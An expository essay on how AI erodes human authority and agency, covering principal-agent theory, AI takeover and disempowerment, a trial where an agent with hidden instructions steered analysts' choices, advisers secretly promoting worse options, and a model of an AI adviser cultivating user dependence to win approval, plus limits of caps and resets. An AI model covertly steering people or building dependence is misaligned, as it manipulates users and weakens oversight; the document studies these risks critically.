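# Authority capture and the loss of human agency as AI amplifies intelligence

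## What it means for people to lose control of a decision

Authority capture happens when effective control over a decision passes to an AI system, or to the people who build and run it, and those with the recognised right to decide cannot easily take it back. As a small example, suppose a bank officer signs a loan refusal after a few minutes with the file, having seen only a score and a recommendation from software the bank rents from another company. Under the bank's rules, the officer made the decision. The officer was free to approve the loan but had no grounds to, which makes it unclear who decided.

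*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A law, a contract or a company's charter can confer formal authority, but real authority depends on who has the information. The loan officer has formal authority, while most of the real authority lies with the software or its supplier.

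Their model has a principal, such as a board, who holds the formal right to choose a project, and an agent who looks into the possible projects for her. At the start neither can tell the projects apart, and at least one would do serious damage, so nobody wants to choose blind. The principal puts in some effort and learns what every project is worth with probability *E*. The agent does the same with probability *e*. If the principal has learned the facts, she picks her favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the agent has, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* (above 0 and at most 1) measures how far their interests coincide. Her expected payoff is

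*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α*·*B* − *g*(*E*)

with *g*(*E*) the cost of her effort. The middle term covers the cases in which she signs whatever the agent proposes. She does so because the proposal beats doing nothing, which is worth zero, and beats guessing, which could be much worse. So with probability (1 − *E*)*e* the agent has real authority, while the principal keeps every formal right she started with. A principal with too many decisions on her desk ends up there more often.

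Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took a harsher view of people who let this happen. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he attributed the danger to "essentially intellectual laziness". But Aghion and Tirole's principal approves because that is her best move given what she knows, not because she is lazy. Telling her to try harder will achieve little unless someone also makes it easier for her to find things out.

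The model fits AI imperfectly because its agent has perks and a career to consider. Software has neither, though the company that sells it has plenty of interests. More importantly, the model assumes that the principal can always overrule the agent and regains real authority as soon as she learns the facts. Capture begins when this is no longer true in practice, perhaps because the officer can no longer assess a file unaided or because the facts arrive after the money has gone elsewhere.

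"Authority capture" is not a settled term, and other writers use "loss of control" and "disempowerment" in various senses. Here it means that real authority passes to a system or its operators in a way that those with formal authority cannot readily reverse. The loss is greater when it is harder to reverse. A bank that would need two years to replace its software has lost more authority than one that could stop using it within days.

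Losing control of a decision threatens human agency, the capacity of people, alone or together, to set their own aims and make outcomes follow from their choices. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency in general as a set of capacities that come in degrees, including representing the situation, having goals, choosing, planning, learning from results and doing all this without outside control. The loan officer still chooses in a limited sense, but knows the applicant only through the score. The officer also has little to learn from, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

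### Amplified intelligence

People build such machines deliberately and for good reasons. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave intelligence amplification its name. The term means using machines to increase what a person or organisation can work out, plan and decide. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) noted that a workman with an engine has about ten thousand times the power of his own muscles. The same ratio applied to thinking would give him an IQ of a million.

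Ashby treated intelligence as the selection of a right answer from many possible ones. Someone who needs a plumber and knows only Brown and Green makes a one-bit choice by picking Green. That choice leads to a much larger one when a secretary finds Green's number among 50,000 others, a selection of 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000). Company directors do something similar when they appoint a personnel manager to pick the staff.

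Nearly all the selecting in the example happens at the later stage, which Ashby's imagined machine carries out "without further reference to the designer". This does no harm with a telephone number, because anyone can ring it and see who answers. Directors who never meet the candidates cannot check the choice as easily.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed dividing the work between people and machines. He had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. Machines could do that preparation. People would set the goals, "at least in the early years", and would also frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. He thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the brain at most of what it does. He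 had also noticed that in some large computer systems already running, the remaining people were there "more to help than to be helped", mainly doing the jobs that nobody had managed to automate.

Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart adopted Ashby's term, after some hesitation. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he said the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system of a trained human together with language, methods and tools, rather than to a person whose native intelligence had been raised. If so, the system can become far more capable while the human contributes a shrinking share of its decisions.

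Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that fast machines are dangerous because they may finish a task long before anyone understands how they did it, so human criticism comes too late to help. He imagined a bottle factory set to maximise output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also compared the people in charge of fast machines to patients with ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because they get no signal of where their limbs are. Similarly, an off switch does not help someone who cannot tell when to press it. Wiener also observed that a Roman slaveholder wanted his slave to be both intelligent and subservient and could not fully have both. He supposed that the clever Greek slave must often have dominated his master's actions. Aghion and Tirole modelled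 this distinction between formal and real authority some 37 years later.

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI amplifies intelligence. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects, a baseline that doesn't show what later systems can do.

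Freelance projects test whether a system can do a job that someone else has specified. Choosing what to try next is closer to the work that Licklider reserved for people. Researchers could test that ability by having a model and human experts design experiments for the same problem, running them all on the same equipment, and comparing how much computing each side needed to reach a given result.

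A high score on either kind of test would not show that anyone had lost authority, because people would still set the tasks and be free to reject the answers. But the higher the score, the more they would stand to lose by rejecting them. Someone who overrules an adviser whose judgment is usually worse than their own risks little and is often right. If the adviser's judgment is usually better, overruling it will more often than not make the outcome worse, so a sensible person will do it less and less.

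### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

People can lose control of a single loan decision or of their whole civilisation, and it helps to have different terms for different kinds of loss. The philosopher Bales (2024) offers three such terms in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*.

Domination is illegitimate power over someone. Bales roughly defines power over people as the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, which doesn't necessarily disempower them. A basketball coach, for example, decides how each player trains and where they play, with the team's consent and for the team's good. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes such power illegitimate, but suggests it matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or without responding to them at all. Software that rejects an applicant without giving reasons or allowing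 an appeal comes close to domination.

Incapacitation is the loss of power to do things, above all to build a flourishing life with food, shelter, social ties and worthwhile projects. If every lender in a town relies on the same score, an applicant with a bad one may lose the chance to buy a home, even if each bank explains its decision.

Humanity as a whole is disenfranchised when people no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation, whether through democratic consultation or even through a human dictator. This can happen without incapacitation, because a system that ran the world kindly and well might leave everyone fed, housed and busy but with no say in civilisation's future.

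Bales wrote about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI would gain great power, though he guessed that it would not seek power insatiably. He concluded that the most radical forms of disempowerment would need extremely strong forms of AI empowerment, and he called the case for expecting such empowerment speculative. He left aside two other routes to disempowerment: a group of people could use AI to seize power over everyone else, or AI could make the world too complex for people to understand and steer. Neither route requires AI that seeks power, and neither does gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and state step by step as AI replaces their participation.

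### Control over what people care about

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goals would not come about anyway, as a sunrise would. This is broader than the meaning in much of the writing on "loss of control", which is about control of the AI itself. Controlling an AI is no use to people who still cannot get what they need, just as a great harvest does not feed a farmer who cannot cook. Under the paper's definition, people might keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems around them. They might also lose control without any AI gaining it, for example when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts.

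On this account, anyone in control must be able to set and reset goals. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The parts of the system they rely on must work toward roughly the same goals as the whole. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level.

The bank wants few defaults and gets them, so it is in control of its overall results, even if none of its staff can explain a single refusal. The officer does not have that kind of control over an individual application, and the applicant has none at all.

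An organisation whose software has delivered the desired result for ten years has not learned whether it could get a different one, so it cannot tell control from lucky agreement. The definition avoids this problem by requiring that people can reset their goals. This suggests a practical test, which is whether a bank's lending changes when its directors decide to lend to a different sort of customer. Chin and colleagues illustrate their framework but do not measure how often real institutions would pass this test.

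### When delegation adds to agency

Delegation means giving a task or decision to another party while keeping the power to change the terms or take it back. (Aghion and Tirole use the word for transferring the formal right itself, after which the principal cannot overrule the agent.) Delegation in the first sense can give people more agency. In Chai and Railton's example of a driverless taxi, the passenger names the destination and the car works out the rest, including manoeuvres too quick for it to consult anyone. A taxi that needed instructions for every turn would be useless. The passenger controls less of the driving, which brings risks that Chai and Railton take seriously, but a passenger who cannot drive can now go where they like.

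Licklider's diary suggests that delegating clerical work can also let people pursue aims that previously weren't worth the effort. He admitted that what he chose to attempt depended, to an embarrassing degree, on how much clerical work it would involve. Aghion and Tirole find that delegating a decision relieves an overloaded principal and gives the agent more reason to investigate. Only the relief for the principal fully applies to AI, because software doesn't put in less effort because someone might overrule it.

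One difference between the taxi and the loan software is revocability. The passenger can change the destination or get out. The bank may have a right to cancel its contract, but it could hardly use that right if cancelling would halt all lending for a year.

People also need some understanding of the system, though less than is sometimes demanded. The passenger does not need to know how the car recognises a cyclist, only to notice that it is heading for the wrong side of town. Like the patient with ataxia in Wiener's example, the officer lacks the feedback needed to correct a mistake, because a mistaken refusal and a correct one look identical on the screen.

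Control also depends on having alternatives. A bank that has dismissed its credit analysts can switch off its lending software, but then nobody is left to assess the loans. Good alternatives can make up for limited understanding. A passenger who can call three other taxi firms doesn't need to know much about any of them. Alternatives help much less if all the firms run the same system.

### The system and its operators

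When real authority leaves the officer, it passes to the system's operators, to the system itself, or to both. Operators are the people who build, configure or run a system and can change how it behaves. If managers at the software company chose the cut-off that led to the refusal, then they made the decision as operators, even though their names are not on the letter. If the refusal instead came from a pattern that the software learned in training, which nobody chose or knows about, then real authority lies with the system. This can be true even if the software doesn't want anything, because its output settles the matter without any person's judgment.

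Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to commercial AI. He argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off on the decisions. Park describes three levels of control. The vendor shapes the model's values in training, the client organisation writes the prompts and designs the workflow, and the user asks the questions. Clients and users can adjust their own levels but cannot loosen what the vendor has fixed, even though the managers remain responsible for the decisions.

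How people can regain authority over a decision depends partly on whether it has passed to the AI system's operator or to the system itself. If the operator holds it, the operator can change the system's behaviour, and a court or regulator can order it to. If the system holds it, the operator may be no better able than the bank to explain why an application was refused, and an order to stop the practice behind the refusal would require someone to identify that practice. An applicant with a complaint needs to know whether the operator or the system holds the authority, but the officer who signed the refusal letter may be unable to tell them.

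## How experts adopt an AI's judgment as their own

The loan officer signed the refusal for lack of any grounds to object. An expert should be harder to lead, because she can read an analysis, find its weak step and try another. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption about experts who hand work to an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The assumption is that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert still decides what to measure and how to read unclear evidence.

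In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial. All three worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and the agent in the trial was an Anthropic product.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what difference an intervention made. Each played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for any member farm that wanted it. The cooperative's board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), the board had set a threshold of about a 3 to 4 per cent gain in productivity. Participants worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and submitted an estimate, a confidence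 interval and a recommendation.

Farms that volunteer for advice may differ from farms that don't, so the data could not settle the matter without some decisions about method. There were four, which the data scientist Stephen Turner (2026) sets out in *AI advice and expert judgment*:

- Productivity could mean crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost. A farm that grows the same crop with less fertiliser improves only on the cost measure.
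- The analyst could compare the levels of productivity on different farms, adjusting for other differences between them, or use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time.
- The estimate could cover the whole membership or only the farms that had enrolled.
- Each farm could count equally, or large producers could count for more.

A competent analyst could defend either option in each case. For every participant and every decision, including the final recommendation, the researchers flipped a coin to choose the option the agent would favour. They gave the agent hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option. The German site KIberblick, in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), adds that the agent was not to falsify data and was to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option.

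The coin matters because agreement alone proves nothing about influence. Suppose the agent had always favoured difference-in-differences and most analysts had used it. They might have followed the agent, or they might have learned the method as students and paid the agent no attention. With a coin flip, analysts who already prefer a given option are equally likely to get an agent that favours it or one that opposes it. Any gap between the two groups, beyond what chance would produce, must then come from the agent's lean:

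effect = P(chooses A | agent favours A) − P(chooses A | agent favours B)

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent leaned toward 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A fair coin set the agent's lean, and participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent leaned toward it than when it leaned toward the alternative (p < 0.001). Both figures describe the same result, because the matching rate is one half plus half the effect. If nobody chose an option merely to defy the agent, the agent's lean determined about 72% of the decisions. The other 28% would have been the same whichever way the agent leaned, and half of those matched its lean by chance.

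KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position, and compares this to anchoring, the tendency of a first suggestion to pull later judgments toward it. In 39% of decisions the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

Taking a side beforehand gave participants limited protection against the agent's influence. When the agent contradicted them, 60% switched sides. That rate was 53 percentage points higher than among participants whose agent agreed with them, so ordinary second thoughts explain very little of the switching.

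Fifty people is a small sample, but an effect of 72 points is far too large to attribute to that. The researchers also registered their plan of analysis after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection registration gives against choosing whichever analysis favors the hypothesis. This too matters more for the borderline results than for the main one. A more serious limit is that everyone did the same task, on synthetic data, with an agent instructed to take sides. An agent that laid out both options would presumably have influenced people less.

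### How small choices settled the recommendation

The agent's lean had a much weaker effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). If the lean made no difference, a gap at least that large would still turn up about 7 times in 100, and researchers usually want fewer than 5. The trial measured this effect less precisely than the effect on analytical decisions, because each participant made four of those decisions but only one recommendation. The result is compatible with no effect and with one a good deal larger than 17 points. The researchers also tested whether the agent could get people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. That effect was 23 points and also not significant (p = 0.110).

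An exploratory analysis suggests that the analysts' deference on technical points also shaped their final recommendations. Using only the results of the coin flips for the four analytical decisions, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

The agent probably influences the analyst's recommendation through the estimate. Suppose one combination of methods gives an estimated gain from the advice of 5 per cent, and another gives 2 per cent. The board has already set the minimum gain that would justify expansion, so an honest analyst with the first estimate will recommend it and an equally honest analyst with the second will not. The agent doesn't need to push either analyst further, because the earlier choices of method have mostly determined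 the recommendation.

This finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily. The researchers did not plan the analysis beforehand, and the difference between 82% and 61% is about ten recommendations. With so few cases, a rule for predicting them can fit chance features of the sample. But the mechanism is ordinary arithmetic, and it would work the same way if a human assistant chose the methods.

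Every option was defensible, so no single choice of method did harm. The recommendation could have, because it would determine whether farms kept their advisory service. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the analyst had formal authority over the recommendation, but whoever set the agent's lean had much of the real authority. The trial did not show authority capture, though, because participants could have overruled the agent at any moment by asking a question and doing a few minutes' work.

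### What the analysts remembered

Afterwards, participants could usually say correctly what they had decided, and over half felt that the recommendation belonged more to them than to the agent. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. According to KIberblick, nobody suspected that the agent's position had been fixed beforehand, and the people who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

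People asked to justify a method normally give reasons for it, not the name of whoever suggested it. An economist who learned difference-in-differences from her supervisor doesn't credit him in every report. So the 15% figure doesn't necessarily mean that participants who left out the agent were hiding anything or had forgotten it. But a board reading their justifications couldn't tell how much of the judgment came from software. Turner also concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

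Experts have misjudged outside influence in other settings too. In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, the neuroscience writer Tim Requarth (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listed prices influenced their valuations as strongly as they influenced those of undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and pointed to the property's features and the neighbourhood. Requarth argues that expertise helps people notice when a suggestion is wrong, but may not help them notice when their whole sense of the problem has shifted.

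Herdağdelen and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had persuaded participants or whether they had just gone along with it. The difference matters because an analyst who was persuaded has used her own judgment and could defend the choice to a hostile board, whereas one who went along has only approved it. Participants in a study also have little reason to hold out when both options are acceptable, and a professional with a reputation at stake might argue more. The coin settled the choice in either case, but the remedy differs. Better arguments for the other side would help someone who had been persuaded by hearing only one side, but would do little for someone who wasn't weighing arguments.

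### Fewer mistakes, same deference

The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with it. The median time was 65 minutes with AI, against 90 without. However, the coin flips decided only which option the agent favoured, not who worked with it. People who used AI may have differed from those who didn't in skill, working habits or familiarity with current tools, so these figures alone don't show how much of the improvement the agent caused. Such differences probably don't fully explain so wide a gap, but the evidence for the 72-point effect is much stronger.

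Analyses can improve even as experts adopt an AI's judgment as their own. A serious flaw is one that a second expert could point out and the first would have to concede. Weighting farms equally is not a flaw of this kind, so a reviewer who looks only for mistakes will rightly pass the report. An analyst even has good reason to defer more as the agent's code improves, because she has seen it get the checkable parts right. She then has to decide whether that record is evidence about choices that nobody can check.

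Expertise may protect people mainly where there is an error to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 20 professionals to think aloud while using the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, so they completed less. In the farming trial, by contrast, none of experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably changed how far people followed the lean, IT之家 reports. The trial's 50 participants were too few to rule out a modest difference, and nearly a third had at most two years in professional analysis. The participants were also new to farming, so they depended more on advice about what to measure than an agricultural economist would have.

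### Résumés and racial bias

Most research on people's reliance on AI uses questions with right answers, so researchers can identify overreliance, which means accepting a wrong recommendation. The farming trial had no standard for judging a recommendation wrong. An earlier hiring experiment had one, although the error appears only in the pattern of decisions.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations across 1,526 scenarios. Each scenario had five male candidates. Two were White, two came from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic), and the fifth was unqualified for the job. A separate panel had rated the work histories of the four qualified candidates about equally good. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system.

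Wilson and Caliskan (2025) report in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that people who saw no AI recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose White and non-White candidates at nearly equal rates (49.3% to 50.7% without AI). When the system favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to about 90% of the time. They picked a majority-White set 90.4% of the time when the system favoured White candidates for high-status jobs, and a majority-non-White set 90.7% of the time when its bias ran against the stereotype. Because the effect was almost as strong in both directions, it is hard to argue that the system merely gave participants an excuse to act on prejudices they already had.

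The design also shows how such a bias can escape notice. In the most biased conditions, the system recommended both candidates from the favoured group. A participant who accepted both could give the third place to someone from the other group. The shortlist would then look mixed, and everyone on it would be qualified. Only someone who compared many shortlists would see that race determined which group got two places and which got one.

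Some participants who thought the system's recommendations were poor or unimportant still followed its bias under certain conditions. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson said participants were also more willing to accept bias when it was not obvious. The influence can be reduced, since participants selected 13% more candidates who did not fit the stereotype when they first took a test of unconscious associations. The participants were not professional recruiters, although previous hiring experience made no measurable difference.

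An AI can also steer people towards a worse option when one option is clearly best. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about financial or emotional decisions. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three designed to be worse. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option raised the odds that people preferred it by roughly 5 to 8 times. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called those advisers helpful. The decisions were everyday ones, such as choosing a fitness tracker, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts. But the researchers knew which option each deceptive adviser was promoting and could check people's choices against it, whereas an auditor of the farming recommendation would have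 no such target to check against.

### One adviser, many experts

Before AI, the cooperative's recommendation would also have depended arbitrarily on which analyst it hired. The cooperative could address this by hiring a second analyst. If the two disagreed, the board learned that the answer depended on the choice of method, and could ask about that choice. This works only if the second analyst's judgment is at least partly independent of the first's.

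In the trial, separate coin flips set the leans of each participant's agent, so the leans varied and the analysts ended up divided. In ordinary use, agents aren't assigned leans at random. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. A hundred analysts using that agent would mostly get the same advice.

Suppose five analysts work separately, and each is equally likely to pick either of two methods. All five will agree about 6% of the time. If they instead use agents that all favor the same method, and each analyst follows the agent at the trial's rate of 86%, all five will agree about 47% of the time, nearly always on the agent's side. A board that sees five matching reports will take them for strong evidence, when much of the agreement is one opinion counted five times, which the researchers call false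 consensus. Few of the analysts mention the agent, so nothing in the reports would correct the board's impression.

Advice that improves each person's judgment can make a group's judgment worse if everyone follows it. If five analysts each reach the right answer 70% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote among them is right about 84% of the time, because three or more are seldom wrong at once. If all five instead follow one adviser that is right 80% of the time, each improves by ten points, but the vote is now right only 80% of the time. Economists and computer scientists call this problem algorithmic monoculture. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) trace the idea to work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, and suggest that people who take advice from chatbots may be creating a monoculture of advice. Whether the group loses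 accuracy depends on the numbers, since following an adviser that was right 95% of the time would beat the vote.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also note that the effect would be weaker if people used different models, asked different questions, had one system check another, or distrusted the advice. The 91% figure comes from a single task, and real analysts would describe the problem to the agent in their own ways. An uninstructed agent might also push its preferences less strongly than the one in the trial, in which case people would follow it less than 86% of the time. Nobody has yet measured how far these factors offset one another across a profession.

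Some evidence suggests that models also lean consistently to one side on other subjects. *BiasLab* (2026) tested language models on disputed workplace questions, such as remote work and gaps in employment, and found steady preferences for one side where a neutral adviser would have summarised the evidence. The models uniformly favoured using AI in hiring, so a company that asks one whether to adopt such tools will tend to be told yes. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports on the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in actual use. Systemic rejection means that the same applicant is likely to be rejected by one employer after another, which would be less likely if employers decided independently.

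Science faces a similar risk. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026 and warned that AI's distinctive analytical choices could shape collective beliefs about the economy and society. A second team that repeats a study with the same agent may reproduce the original choices of method as well as the result. Herdağdelen and colleagues extend this concern to AI safety research, where several teams might use the same model to help judge whether AI systems are safe. If they all reach the same verdict, an outsider would need to know which choices the model suggested to each team before treating the verdicts as separate evidence.

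## How reliance on an AI adviser grows

The analysts in the farming trial spent about an hour with their agent. In ordinary life, people use the same assistant for months, and the share of its advice they follow may change over that time. If that share rises with use, a test in the first week will understate how much they rely on the assistant in the tenth month.

Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models this process mathematically. The paper addresses boxing, an old AI safety proposal to keep a powerful system harmless by letting it only answer questions. Oberman accepts that the person reading the answers can ignore any one of them, but doubts that this remains true over a long relationship. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she follows the route turn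 by turn and could not work it out alone. She still wants to go to the same places, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

### The model

The central quantity is the influence coefficient *ε*, the share of a person's behaviour that currently follows the advice (in other words, her reliance). At *ε* = 0 she ignores the adviser, and at *ε* = 1 she does whatever it recommends. In each round *t* the adviser sends a message *m*, and the person's situation *x* changes according to

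*x*(t+1) ~ (1 − *ε*(t))·*T*₀(*x*(t)) + *ε*(t)·*D*(*x*(t), *m*(t))

Here *T*₀ stands for the likely results of what she would have done anyway, and *D* for the likely results of following the message's advice. She follows the advice with probability *ε* and her own default with probability 1 − *ε*. For the analytical decisions in the farming trial, *ε* was about 0.72.

What distinguishes the model from a simple account of advice is that *ε* itself moves:

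*ε*(t+1) = (1 − *δ*)·*ε*(t) + *η*·(1 − *ε*(t))

In each round, a fraction *δ* of the person's existing reliance fades, and the message turns a fraction *η* of their remaining independence into new reliance. A plain, useful answer has an *η* of zero, while a flattering message or one that encourages dependence has a higher *η*. Growth slows as reliance, *ε*, approaches 1, because there is less independence left to convert. If the adviser sends the same kind of message indefinitely, reliance settles at *η*/(*η* + *δ*), which is two-thirds when *η* = 0.02 and *δ* = 0.01.

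Oberman measures a person's power by what that person can guarantee herself whatever the adviser recommends. The person loses nothing in practice if the adviser always recommends what she would have done anyway. But if *ε* is 0.6 and the adviser changes its recommendations, 60% of her behaviour changes too. Oberman proves that a higher *ε* never improves the person's guarantee, provided the adviser can recommend anything she could do herself.

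### When building dependence pays

Suppose the adviser's reward is the approval its user gives each message, such as a thumbs-up. Each round, it sends either a plain answer, which is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance, or a cultivating message, which builds reliance at rate *η*. The cultivating message is slightly less useful, so it gets *c* less approval. Oberman also assumes that people who already rely on an adviser second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher, which adds *αε* to each round's approval.

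Cultivating is therefore an investment. The adviser gives up *c* now and, starting from *ε* = 0, gains *αη* in the next round and a little less in each round after that as the reliance fades. The value of those later gains depends on the discount factor *γ*, the weight the adviser gives the next round relative to the present one. (A *γ* of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about 20 rounds.) The gains add up to *αηγ*/(1 − *γ*(1 − *δ*)), which exceeds the cost when *γ* is above

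*γ*\* = *c* / (*αη* + *c*(1 − *δ*))

The adviser does best by always answering plainly below this threshold, but above it does better by cultivating at first. Any training or planning that selects for total approval over a long enough relationship would favour the cultivating messages, even if nobody gave the adviser a desire for influence.

In Oberman's worked example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task that she values at 1 and an easy alternative worth 0. She might be a student who can work through a problem or copy a finished solution. Alone she would always choose the hard task, but both kinds of message push her towards the easy one, so she can guarantee herself only 1 − *ε* per round. The example sets *α* = 1, *c* = 0.1, *η* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0, so reliance never fades during the relationship.

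The threshold *γ*\* is 0.1/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 0.909. An adviser with *γ* = 0.95 is above this threshold, so it gains by cultivating. The first cultivating message adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round. Discounted at 0.95, those additions are worth 0.01 × 19 = 0.19 in total, which is more than the 0.1 the adviser gives up by sending the message.

Each further message converts 1% of a smaller remainder, so its value is 0.19 × (1 − *ε*). This falls to 0.1 when *ε* is about 0.47, which by Oberman's formula takes 64 cultivating messages in a row. After that, the adviser always answers plainly. The student can now count on doing the work she values in only about 53% of rounds. A more patient adviser, with *γ* = 0.99, would keep cultivating until *ε* reached about 0.90.

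Suppose her reliance resets to zero after every 15 rounds. The first cultivating message can then produce gains in only 14 later rounds. These gains total about 0.097, just under the loss from sending the message, so the best policy is never to cultivate. With 16 rounds per session, the gains total about 0.102, which exceeds the loss, so cultivating is worthwhile.

Passing that threshold makes little difference at first. In a 16-round session, only the first message is worth sending, so reliance reaches 1% before the reset. In a 30-round session, 12 messages would be worth sending, and reliance would reach about 11%.

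The line depends heavily on *η*, which nobody has measured. If *η* were 0.02, the adviser would benefit from cultivating in sessions of only seven rounds. If it were 0.005, *γ*\* would rise to about 0.952, and the same adviser would never cultivate, however long the relationship lasted. The example shows how an incentive can appear as a relationship gets longer, but it gives a developer no reason to choose 15 rounds over 50.

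### Checks, caps and resets

The first of the three safeguards Oberman compares is a one-time check before launch. It certifies that people currently follow no more than a certain share of the advice and that no message can shift their behaviour by more than their current reliance allows. The second condition is always met. If someone follows advice 10% of the time, no message can change the probability of what she does by more than 10 percentage points, but once she follows it half the time, a message can change that probability by 50 points and still meet the condition. Oberman proves that no limit calculated from the launch figure alone, without regard to how long the relationship will last, can rule out a nearly total loss of what she could guarantee, though such a loss need not happen.

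A cap holds *ε* below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversations. An organisation might try to impose one by having staff decide a set share of cases before they see any advice. With a cap of *ε̄*, a person's guarantee can fall by at most *ε̄*/(1 − *γ*)² in total, but this general limit is often too loose to be useful. If each round is worth at most 1 and *γ* is 0.95, the person can gain at most 20 in total, while the limit on the loss under a 10% cap is 40. The cap would have to be below 5% for the limit to rule out even a total loss. In the student's case, where one round has no effect on the next, a 10% cap does hold the loss to 10% per round.

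Even with a cap, the adviser still gains by cultivating reliance up to the permitted level. The cap also does not undo the effects of advice that the person has already followed. Oberman illustrates this with a good state and a bad state, where nobody can leave the bad one, as when someone resigns and the employer fills the job. If *ε* stays at 5% and the adviser recommends resignation in every round, the probability that the person has lost the job after 45 rounds is about 90%, even though she ignored nearly all the advice.

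A reset returns reliance to a baseline at regular intervals. If the intervals are short enough, as in the 15-round sessions, resets remove the adviser's incentive to cultivate reliance. They do not bring back the job or limit the adviser's influence within a session, which may be large if the person arrives trusting the adviser or if the adviser builds rapport quickly.

Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but the reset has to remove the person's reliance, and deleting the machine's memory may not do that. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one randomly assigned group, the chatbot kept nothing from one session to the next. People in that group still reported taking more of its advice, feeling closer to it and finding it more useful as the sessions went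 on. All three measures rose about as fast as in the group whose chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations. The increases were small (about 0.08 standard deviations per session for advice uptake), and because every group used a chatbot, part of the rise may come from people getting used to the study. Still, the trial offers no evidence that deleting chat histories limits reliance.

A cap blocks good advice along with bad, and a reset discards context that makes an assistant more useful. Neither safeguard prevents people from losing skills they no longer use, an effect the model does not include.

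### What the model assumes

The model's most questionable assumption is that people either follow the advice or do what they would have done without it. This leaves out people who use the advice to form a different plan, such as a driver who is told to turn left, infers that there is traffic ahead, and chooses a third route.

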